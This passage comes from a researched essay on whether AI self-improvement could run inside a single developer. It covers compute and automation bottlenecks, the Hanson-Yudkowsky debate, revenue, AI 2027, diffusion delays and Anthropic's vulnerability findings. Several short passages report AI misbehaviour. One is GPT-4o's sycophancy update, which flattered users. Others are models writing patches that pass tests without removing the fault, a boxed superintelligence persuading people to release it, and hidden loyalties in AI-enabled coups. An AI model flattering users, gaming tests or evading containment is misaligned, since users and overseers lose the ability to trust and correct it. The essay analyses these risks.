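Forethought concludes that retraining would not stop progress from accelerating, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. A separate theoretical analysis in the note gives a smaller delay than the simulation, but only because it assumes that training runs are already very short when the intelligence explosion begins. The simulation's estimate is therefore more applicable to a company that starts with three-month runs.

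Some research steps also have to be done one after another. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), by Epoch AI's head of economics, gives the example of a factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. They couldn't avoid this by running every possible experiment at once, because there are too many. A model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each weight could take only two values.

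Trammell argues that research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. This technology includes anything that helps divide the work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates a team of agents. If it let only 100,000 researchers work usefully at once, a company with 20 million would get no more from them than from 100,000.

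What happens next depends on how fast these methods improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, they do not hold it back, and the standard models are right.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

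Nobody has good evidence about which case applies. AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because they can start with the same knowledge and share their work without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr. He also notes that AI systems could speed up research by becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous, which his limit does not rule out.

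### When people still do part of the work

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate the benefit of adding processors, also shows how much partial automation can achieve. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of research. If it makes that part ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes 5.3 times as fast. Making it a hundred times as fast raises the total only to 9.2, and no improvement can raise it above 10. The maximum is 2 if AI can speed up half the work, 20 if it can speed up 95% and 100 if it can speed up 99%. The last few per cent therefore matter more than all the automation that came before them.

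*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested whether the law holds for groups of AI agents. Adding agents helped less when some steps depended on others, and hardly at all when most steps had to be done in order.

At Anthropic, for example, Claude writes code faster than engineers can review it, so making Claude write faster would mostly lengthen the review queue. If review was originally a fifth of the work and people kept doing all of it at the same speed, output could rise at most fivefold. Anthropic could let models do more of the reviewing, but its staff would then have to trust code that no person had checked.

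Other tasks may be harder to hand over. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supposes that 10% of scientific work consists of new insights, each of which depends on the last. Adding agents cannot speed up this sequence, so it could make science at most about ten times as fast. But the 10% is an assumption, and systems that reached each insight faster than people do could still speed up the sequence.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human enthusiasts compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents may have used up the easy ideas without being able to find harder ones. The agents' results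 come from a single run, and better models might get further.

Amdahl's law is the strictest case, because it assumes that doing more of one task can never make up for doing less of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more general maximum for research in which AI does a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

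Here sigma measures how easily one task can replace another, and is below 1. If AI does 90% of the tasks and sigma is 0, the maximum speedup is 10 times, as in Amdahl's law. If sigma is 0.5, people can partly compensate for scarce judgement with more experiments and analysis, and the maximum rises to 100 times. Tasks that resist automation therefore limit acceleration, but progress could still be far faster than today's.

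The share of tasks that are automated could also keep growing. If the share left to people halved every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law would rise from 10 to 20 to 40 times. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. It is unknown whether it would spread that fast, because there is little evidence about which tasks will remain difficult to automate.

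The paper's best-known estimate assumes there are no such bottlenecks. A column on the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector of the economy would be enough for explosive growth. In the model, AI improves both software and chips, and higher output pays for more of each. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production.

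Davidson and colleagues stress that the 13% figure assumes a sigma of 1 between tasks, so the work left to people never holds back the rest. They think such bottlenecks are important in reality. The figure also assumes that AI is used throughout the economy, so it is a poor guide to an internal loop. Even past the threshold, growth could take many decades to become dramatic.

### Running short of text

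Developers have needed more text as their training runs have grown. Under the corrected 2022 recipe, a developer with 100 times as much compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems more capable than they are.

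A shortage of text would be less serious for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, because its training runs would not grow in the same way. It could still miss out on improvements from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most apparent algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They expect better filtering of pretraining text to give a one-time gain, whereas developers could keep producing new material for post-training, partly with AI. The evidence on filtering is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three, though the makers of one newer dataset claim a tenfold gain.

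The most promising substitute for human text is reinforcement learning with automatic checks, in which the model learns from its own attempts. The main limits on this source of training data are compute and the number of good problems, and AI systems can help write more problems.

Training that relies on automatic checks works less well on tasks where no program can recognise a good answer. Ord points out that even unlimited compute might not make current systems good at such tasks. But a lack of data need not stop an internal loop, because it would hold back AI research only to the extent that the research depends on judgement that nobody can check automatically. Users might supply some of the missing data.

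### How an explosion could flatten

If a developer overcame all these obstacles, growth would still reach a limit. Ord lists several kinds, and the highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and could lose a game if its opponent had a large enough advantage. The next highest is the limit of what any mind could do with the available matter and energy, since the solar system has only one star and expanding beyond it would be slow.

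Growth could stop much earlier. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use its chips inefficiently. Missing training data could keep a system from learning certain skills. The first AI system in the chain might also have weaknesses that all its successors inherit.

A period of rapid growth can also end because particular components have little room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, so it can be made at most twice as fast on that chip.

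Ord describes the approach to a ceiling K with an equation for logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

While A is small, the second term has little effect and growth is close to exponential. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is 10% below its starting value. At half the ceiling it has fallen by half, and at the ceiling it is zero. Growth may slow because few improvements remain, or because the system has become too large or complicated to improve easily.

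A minimum generation time limits how fast A can grow, but not how high it can go. Ord expects fast exponential growth in that case, which requires each cycle to increase A by a fixed percentage. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear.

The graph alone would give little warning that A was nearing its ceiling. If A had been doubling every two weeks, it would go from a tenth of the ceiling to nine-tenths in only about thirteen weeks. The choice of measure could also mislead. Ord's example is the average time a system works before making a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even if it can do only a narrow range of tasks.

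Ord warns against assuming that every explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence. Two developers that started with different designs or data could end at different levels, and both could end far below what is physically possible.

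## Whether self-improvement needs outside users, data and revenue

Every developer faces limits on compute, training time and automation, whether or not it releases its systems. A developer that released none would also have no customers to report faults, bring unfamiliar problems or pay for chips. Well before today's language models existed, people were arguing about whether a project could keep improving under those conditions.

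### One project or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether one AI project could race ahead of everyone else. "Foom" is slang for very fast self-improvement.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. The company might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries, which is very close to an internal loop. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. By his count, only three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

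The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

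Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback was too weak, because each improvement did too little to help produce further ones. Better computers helped Engelbart's engineers somewhat, but the engineers' minds did not run on those computers.

Yudkowsky also argued that a project needs other people less as it takes over more of its own supply chain. If a laboratory finds a way to make chips 50% better, little changes until someone builds a new factory. But if simulated researchers ran ten thousand times as fast as people and could apply each improvement to themselves immediately, a lead of 50 minutes would be worth almost a year of research.

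Hanson thought that futurists habitually overestimate how independent a small group can be. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and they stay far ahead. He distinguished an AI system's architecture (its most basic design) from its content (the many smaller features that fill in that design). If progress comes mainly from content, many developers with real customers and shared standards will accumulate it together. A project working alone would need a rapid series of deep insights about architecture. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would improve it a millionfold, but he thought even that was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

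Yudkowsky answered that it would be hard to share learning between AI systems with different designs. Two systems that saw an apple for the first time would form concepts of it in what were effectively different languages. Each project would find it easier to do its own learning, so its gains would stay inside the project.

Both writers have turned out to be partly wrong. Hanson was right that AI would need a vast amount of content, but he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Pretraining is close to this, and it has worked much better than he expected. He also thought the first AIs would probably be simulations of human brains, which looks less likely now that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain simulation, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out.

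Yudkowsky was right that developers would usually have their systems learn from raw examples, but he was too pessimistic about sharing between systems. Developers have converged on the transformer, and one model can learn from text another has written. The scaffold the Darwin Gödel Machine discovered also improved the results of models from other companies.

The history supports Hanson's account of how developers got this far, since today's models depend on other people's writing, chips and published research. But it does not show that a developer that already has these needs a continuing supply of them.

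### If weaker systems come first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later revived and extended some of Hanson's arguments. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he considers a more continuous acceleration likelier than a breakthrough within a small group. People can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before they can build the best one. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI system would therefore already have transformed the world by the time the most powerful one arrived.

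In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of about 19% a year for four years, several times the world economy's growth rate in recent decades. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Events up to 2026 fit the first half of his argument. Chatbots and coding agents spread widely while AI systems were still much worse than people at many kinds of work. But the economy has not yet doubled within four years or within one, so his test is still unresolved.

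In Christiano's argument, weaker AI systems come first and transform the world. With an internal loop, weaker systems might still come first, each successor only slightly better than the last, but they would transform the world only if people outside the developer could use them or their results. If the developer built ten systems in turn and released only the tenth, its staff would have seen steady progress while everyone else saw a single jump.

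Christiano's argument gives a reason to doubt that a developer would withhold its weaker systems while building stronger ones. The weaker systems would be worth a great deal of money, so the developer would give up income at each step, and a competitor with something nearly as good could sell it instead.

### Research as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could speed up AI research enormously without an agent that improves itself. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and no single system has to be good at all of them. As developers automate more of these tasks, the technology as a whole improves faster. Drexler regards self-transforming general-purpose agents as a possible product of this process but not a necessary part of it.

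This describes 2025 and 2026 fairly well. AlphaEvolve improved code that Google used to train Gemini but did not rewrite itself, and in AIDE² one agent rewrote another while the models underlying both stayed fixed. But Drexler expected more specialisation than has occurred. The same general model can now write code, read experimental results and suggest the next step, with different tools and instructions for each job.

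The many separate services in Drexler's account could belong to many companies, which would favour Hanson's view, or to a single developer. Drexler gives outsiders a role in improving products. He expects developers to pool data from many copies of a system, use it to produce a better version and send the upgrade to every copy. A developer with a hundred million copies in use would have far more data to pool than one whose systems worked only for its staff.

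### What users find that staff miss

Customers are useful partly because there are so many of them. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, staff who have 100,000 conversations with the model have about a 10% chance of seeing it, whereas customers who have 100 million will run into it about 100 times. Customers also ask about things that nobody at an AI company would think to test.

Tests before release can miss a model's faults, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users and encourage doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its own tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing it three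 days later.

User feedback was also part of the cause. OpenAI had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. More feedback from customers can therefore make a model more popular without making it better at research.

Stix and colleagues point out that released systems are likely to be tested more and to benefit from a wider variety of users. A company may discover an internal system's faults only when the system fails at real work. The company also has less incentive to make the system reliable, because no customers will judge it. But some of the problems that outsiders find arise only because outsiders have access. For example, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, which would matter less in a system that only a few trusted engineers could use.

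AI research probably depends less on customers than almost any other use of AI does, because the developer can check many of the results itself. Chan and colleagues observe that the work is mainly digital, that much of it has clear measures of success, and that AI companies have better data on their own workflows than anyone else. A research agent has to solve the problems of the company's own engineers, whose daily work with agents produces a lot of feedback.

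But a developer that writes its own tests can end up with systems that do well on those tests and not much else. In Epoch AI's trial of models as employees, high benchmark scores did not translate into acceptable work, and a company with no outside users might take longer to notice such a gap. An internal loop has one protection, because each system has to help build the next. If high scores hid poor research ability, progress would eventually disappoint, although the developer might waste several expensive training runs before it understood why.

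### Paying for the chips

Money is a more immediate problem. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted costs were therefore about $20.9 billion, of which revenue covered 48%.

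These figures suggest that OpenAI could not simply close its products and keep operating, but they also show that it already depends heavily on investors. If it stopped serving customers, it would lose the $10 billion but save whatever it spends on serving them. The quarterly loss would rise to about $15.7 billion if those savings came to a quarter of its costs, and would not change if they came to 48%. The true share is uncertain, partly because OpenAI also serves many people who pay nothing.

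Investors could cover a larger loss if they expected a large enough reward. Hanson's hypothetical company UberTool might have attracted them on this basis, since even a very small chance of dominating the world economy might justify the investment. Yudkowsky commented that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted future cash flows, because it would not be acting as if it believed in its own plan. Real investors do care about cash flows, and a developer with growing sales can support its promises with evidence.

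A state could fund the work without expecting a profit, but the cost is very large even for a government. Chan and colleagues report that leading AI companies are spending a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A company could also fund internal AI research with profits from another business, as Google could with advertising.

A developer could also sell what its systems produce without giving anyone access to the systems. It might sell software, chip designs or drug candidates, much as UberTool sold minor patents. Customers would then provide money but little of the feedback that comes from using the model itself.

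The cost of self-improvement depends on how the AI improves. In a software intelligence explosion, the developer uses a fixed stock of chips, so it pays for electricity, staff, maintenance and any rented chips, but not for new data centres. If progress requires ever larger training runs, the developer needs a growing income or investors willing to keep paying more.

### When withholding a model pays

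Customers and researchers compete for the same chips. As a simplified example, suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses half to serve customers, whose payments let it double its total compute every year. Research then gets 50 units in the first year, 100 in the second and 200 in the third. If the developer drops its customers, research gets all 100 units immediately, but the total stops growing.

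After two years, the developer without customers has done 200 unit-years of research and the one with customers has done 150. The one with customers catches up halfway through the third year and then moves ahead. If revenue instead let its total compute quadruple every year, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing, it would catch up after 18 months.

Under Chan and colleagues' assumptions, progress could become ten times as fast within 17 to 27 months of full automation. A developer that expected acceleration that fast might reasonably stop selling access and put everything into research, while one that expected slower progress would do better to keep its customers. Either forecast could easily be wrong, and a developer that dropped its customers too early might not get them back.

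Stix and colleagues argue that this choice will become more tempting because automating AI researchers would give a company more of its scarcest and most valuable labour, and income from selling access might look small by comparison. Another reason to hold a model back is that competitors can use a released model for their own research or train their models on its answers. A developer can try to block this, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifiers, but it cannot easily tell every competitor from an ordinary customer.

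Holding back a model can also help a competitor. Stix and colleagues mention an Anthropic employee who said that the company had a model "as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022", six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If that is accurate, Anthropic had the technology first, but OpenAI got the public's attention and many of the early users.

### Safe Superintelligence's straight shot

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) chose at the start to do without intermediate products. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024, and they announced that it would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Stix and colleagues infer that all the systems SSI built along the way, possibly including some that people would call human-level, would very likely stay inside the company.

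In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that SSI had raised $3 billion. He argued that this went further than it appeared, because larger companies devote much of their compute to serving customers and much of their staff's time to products. This is true, but SSI's $3 billion would still have covered only about four weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing and related infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SSI's plan makes more sense if, as Sutskever believes, the next advances come from new ideas that researchers can test on modest amounts of compute. He described the field as returning to an "age of research".

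He had also become less committed to releasing nothing until the end, and told Patel that he now put more weight on deploying AI gradually and in advance. He said that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would release it in stages. One practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time to build. Another was that people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI and will take it seriously only when they see it. Another point made in the interview was that aircraft and the Linux operating system became more reliable largely because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

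Sutskever's reasons concern safety and public understanding more than self-improvement. He did not say that SSI needed customers to make its systems more intelligent. His change of mind is therefore better evidence that developers have reasons to release systems than that self-improvement inside a company would fail without release.

### The loop in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems specialised in AI research and both sells them and uses them internally. It sells access to early versions, but in January 2027 it decides to keep Agent-2 for its own research instead of releasing it. Agent-3 follows in March and makes algorithmic progress about four times as fast. In July the company publicly releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller and cheaper version. By September Agent-4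 is working inside the company and making roughly a year of algorithmic progress every week.

OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself and earns money from weaker ones. This avoids most of the revenue problem, though the company has to use some of its chips to serve customers. Several of the people Field interviewed expected companies to do something similar. A developer can therefore keep selling AI products while some of the successors it builds are never released to the public.

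In the scenario, keeping Agent-2 internal does not stop Chinese spies from stealing it in February 2027. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies already assume that China has penetrated their systems. Measures strong enough to keep spies out would slow the companies down in their race with competitors, since researchers would presumably have to work with fewer colleagues, tighter access to code and more checks before running anything. A developer that keeps its models internal therefore has to choose between slower research and a greater risk that a rival will get them.

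*AI 2027* is a detailed story, not evidence that events will follow it. It assumes figures for how much each system speeds up research, and everything later in the story depends on them. Kokotajlo, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reminded readers that the group's forecasts would move in both directions. The scenario's most relevant prediction, that a leading company will keep a new model entirely internal from January 2027, is still unresolved. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public but released the similar Fable 5 a few months later.

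### Knowledge of the world outside

A system could become excellent at AI research without learning much about hospitals, factories or elections. It would start with a great deal of knowledge about them from its training text, but some of that would be wrong or out of date, and much practical knowledge is never written down.

Drexler describes medical research as involving laboratory experiments and models of living things, but also patients, doctors, regulators and competing research groups. An AI company could design a thousand possible drugs on its own, but it would have to test them on patients to learn how patients respond.

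A system that talks only to AI researchers may also lack social knowledge. Most of the people it encounters know a lot about AI and want help with technical work, so it may be poor at predicting how a frightened patient or a hostile negotiator would respond. This could limit what the system can do outside the laboratory, but it need not stop the system from building a successor.

A developer can also learn about the world without releasing anything. Its agents can read the web, it can pay doctors and lawyers to write problems and grade answers, and it can run experiments in its own laboratory. Drexler suggests that systems could learn from text, video and large surveys to predict what people approve of. These methods cost money and produce less varied data than millions of customers would, but a developer without users could still learn a lot from them.

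### Chalmers's sealed world

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers considered a much stricter form of isolation, in which people would create AI inside a simulated world. Systems there could evolve and design more intelligent successors without any contact with the physical world. Researchers could find out whether the results were dangerous before deciding whether to let them out. The systems might not know that an outside world existed.

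Chalmers called the ideal case a "leakproof" singularity, in which nothing gets out of the simulation. The systems inside would have no customers or revenue, and they would know only the world their makers had simulated. His argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't rule one out inside the simulation, provided that someone outside kept the computers running. Those computers would still limit the simulation, however fast its inhabitants worked.

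Chalmers concluded that completely sealing off an AI system would be impossible, or at least pointless. To be useful or even interesting to people, the system has to affect them. They must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out. He thought that if they also talked to a sealed-off system that was superintelligent, it might well persuade them to release it.

If Chalmers's seal were perfect, the inhabitants of the simulation could design many generations of successors without the company ever seeing the designs. An internal loop is not sealed in this way. The developer's staff read the systems' results, use their code and decide what to train next, and each of these steps lets information out to the company.

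## How progress inside a laboratory reaches the world, or fails to

A result that a developer's staff can read may still be years away from affecting anyone else. Anthropic expects AI to speed up AI research a great deal, but argues that industry, markets and societies would not change immediately even if AI systems built their own successors. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward, and in the company's words it "can't turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". Anthropic expects bottlenecks like these to set the pace of change for most people, however fast the laboratory works.

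### What intelligence can and cannot shorten

Suppose a new drug takes ten years: four to discover it and six to test it on patients and get it approved. If an AI system discovered the drug in an afternoon, testing and approval would still take six years. Better-designed trials might halve that, but a trial that measures whether patients survive for two years takes at least two years. If AI progress had become ten times as fast, the developer would make thirty years of AI progress at today's pace in the three years it waited for its first drug.

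AI could greatly increase the number of new drugs each year even if every one of them still took six years to test, because many trials can run at the same time if there are enough patients, doctors and clinics. The additional drugs would start arriving only after those six years, but then in large numbers.

Chan and colleagues think even AI systems that surpass people at everything might not speed up technology much, because someone still has to run experiments, build supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. Intelligence can shorten some of this work. Anthropic expects capable robots to follow soon after self-improving AI, and those robots would help build things. The law can also interrupt the use of a finished product. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

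These delays can slow protections more than dangers. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to be more evenly matched in computer security, where both are largely digital, though slow organisations can still hold defenders back.

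### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument that AI's effects will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. In a presentation of the argument, Narayanan separates four stages: a new capability, a product that uses it, early adoption, and adaptation by society. For example, a language model is a capability, and a code editor built on it is a product. Each stage has its own delays. Electric motors did little for factories at first, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around them to get most of the benefit.

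In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor again argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, and that this would hold even if AI improved itself. Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their forecast that economic and social transformation will be slow, "on the timescale of decades".

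They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT users first got models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% used them on any given day. This example supports their case less than it seems to, because use rose dramatically once OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the reasoning mode automatically. Use had stayed low largely because of how the product worked, and a company can change its product quickly, while hospitals and air traffic control are much harder to change.

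Under Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, AI could build many successors inside a laboratory while hospitals and factories stayed much as they were. They doubt that self-improvement would produce superintelligence, and they think AI researchers are nowhere near it. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

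### The case for fast effects

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters, not the most cautious, will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may spend years approving a tool for predicting sepsis, but doctors can ask a chatbot for advice without waiting for that approval. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

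Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two figures measure different things, and both are old. They show how easily each side can find a number that supports its view, since "using AI" can mean anything from asking an occasional question to working in a new way.

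In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly each version could take on harder driving. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so future AI systems might also learn from far less experience. This is a good answer about learning, but it doesn't explain how a manufacturer would convince regulators that the cars were safe or replace the cars already on the road.

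The reply is strongest on who needs to adopt AI for it to matter. It focuses mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are skilled users of their own systems and face little regulation, so objections about slow adoption apply much less to them. The AI Futures Project admits that factories present more barriers, but expects AI to help overcome them, partly by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That last step assumes a system powerful enough to change the institutions that would otherwise slow it down, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system is possible.

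### Thousands of flaws and hundreds of fixes

Computer security is a useful test because fixing software requires no patients or factories, and a developer can send out a fix over the internet. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search for flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Outside security firms check some of the findings first, but Anthropic sends most reports straight to a project's maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a fix, called a patch, and users have to install it.

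Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard. The table compares the November figures with May figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a copy of the dashboard's text posted by Openwall (2026), a software security site.

| Findings in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
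| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number of reports without a known patch roughly tripled over the same period.

Critics use a lower count. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about. Garrity adds in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) that Anthropic's total rose by 11,813 findings between September 8 and November 2, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15.

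The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference between the counts of 217 and 629. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is the better measure of fixes, but it still shows a long lag in fixing flaws. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws. Anthropic sells the models that find them, so neither company is a neutral judge.

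Part of the gap comes from findings that were wrong or unimportant. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, 3,225 had gone to maintainers unchecked. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had spent time analysing 34 of them and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor ones.

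Most of the delay comes from human work. According to Anthropic, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. In the same period, businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could move faster because they were fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers. The comparison is rough, since the businesses may have had easier flaws to fix, but it suggests that the delay depends at least as much on who has to act as on the model's capability.

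Letting AI write the patches would remove some of this work, but it isn't safe yet. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the underlying fault. Newer models may do better, and most flaws are probably simpler than these six.

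A patch also protects only users who have installed it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median delay of 87 days in patching flaws that attackers are already known to exploit. The backlog has not yet led to many known attacks through the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. The count excludes flaws that are still secret.

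These figures also leave out much of the benefit, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without appearing on the dashboard. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview.

### A proof from an unreleased model

Mythos Preview affected all these projects without ever being generally released. An unreleased system can influence the world through anything its owners publish, and some kinds of results can have an effect almost immediately.

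In October 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, well-known methods take about n² steps, and researchers had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. The new method lowers it to 1.9992. For finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

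The proof mattered to theorists immediately. They had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems cannot be solved much faster than by known methods, and those arguments lost their basis. Anyone with the right training could check the proof without access to the model. But ordinary software will hardly benefit, even though using the result requires no trial, factory or regulatory approval. For a million numbers, changing the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves only about 1% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before.

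### Private advantage

A developer can also use a system's results without publishing them. Anthropic reported the flaws it found, but a less scrupulous owner of a similar model could have kept them secret to use in its own attacks.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme version of this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power normally needs soldiers, officials and other supporters, any of whom may refuse. They argue that advanced AI would weaken this protection in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with a hidden loyalty, which others would then use in the army or government. And a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as strategy, persuasion and cyberattack.

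Of the three routes, exclusive access fits an internal loop best, because it requires no release and secrecy increases the advantage. The other two depend on people putting AI systems into armies or governments, which could happen through official contracts without a public release. Stix and colleagues also worry that an intelligence explosion inside a company could let the company's owners accumulate power without anyone outside noticing.

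The argument holds only if the system is good at more than AI research. An excellent designer of training algorithms might be a poor strategist. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a secret adviser would be less dangerous than the argument implies. Chan and colleagues add that rivals with similar systems could act as a check. But the usual delays offer little protection, because a small group that controls a system does not have to wait for millions of people to adopt it.

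### Faults that outlive the system

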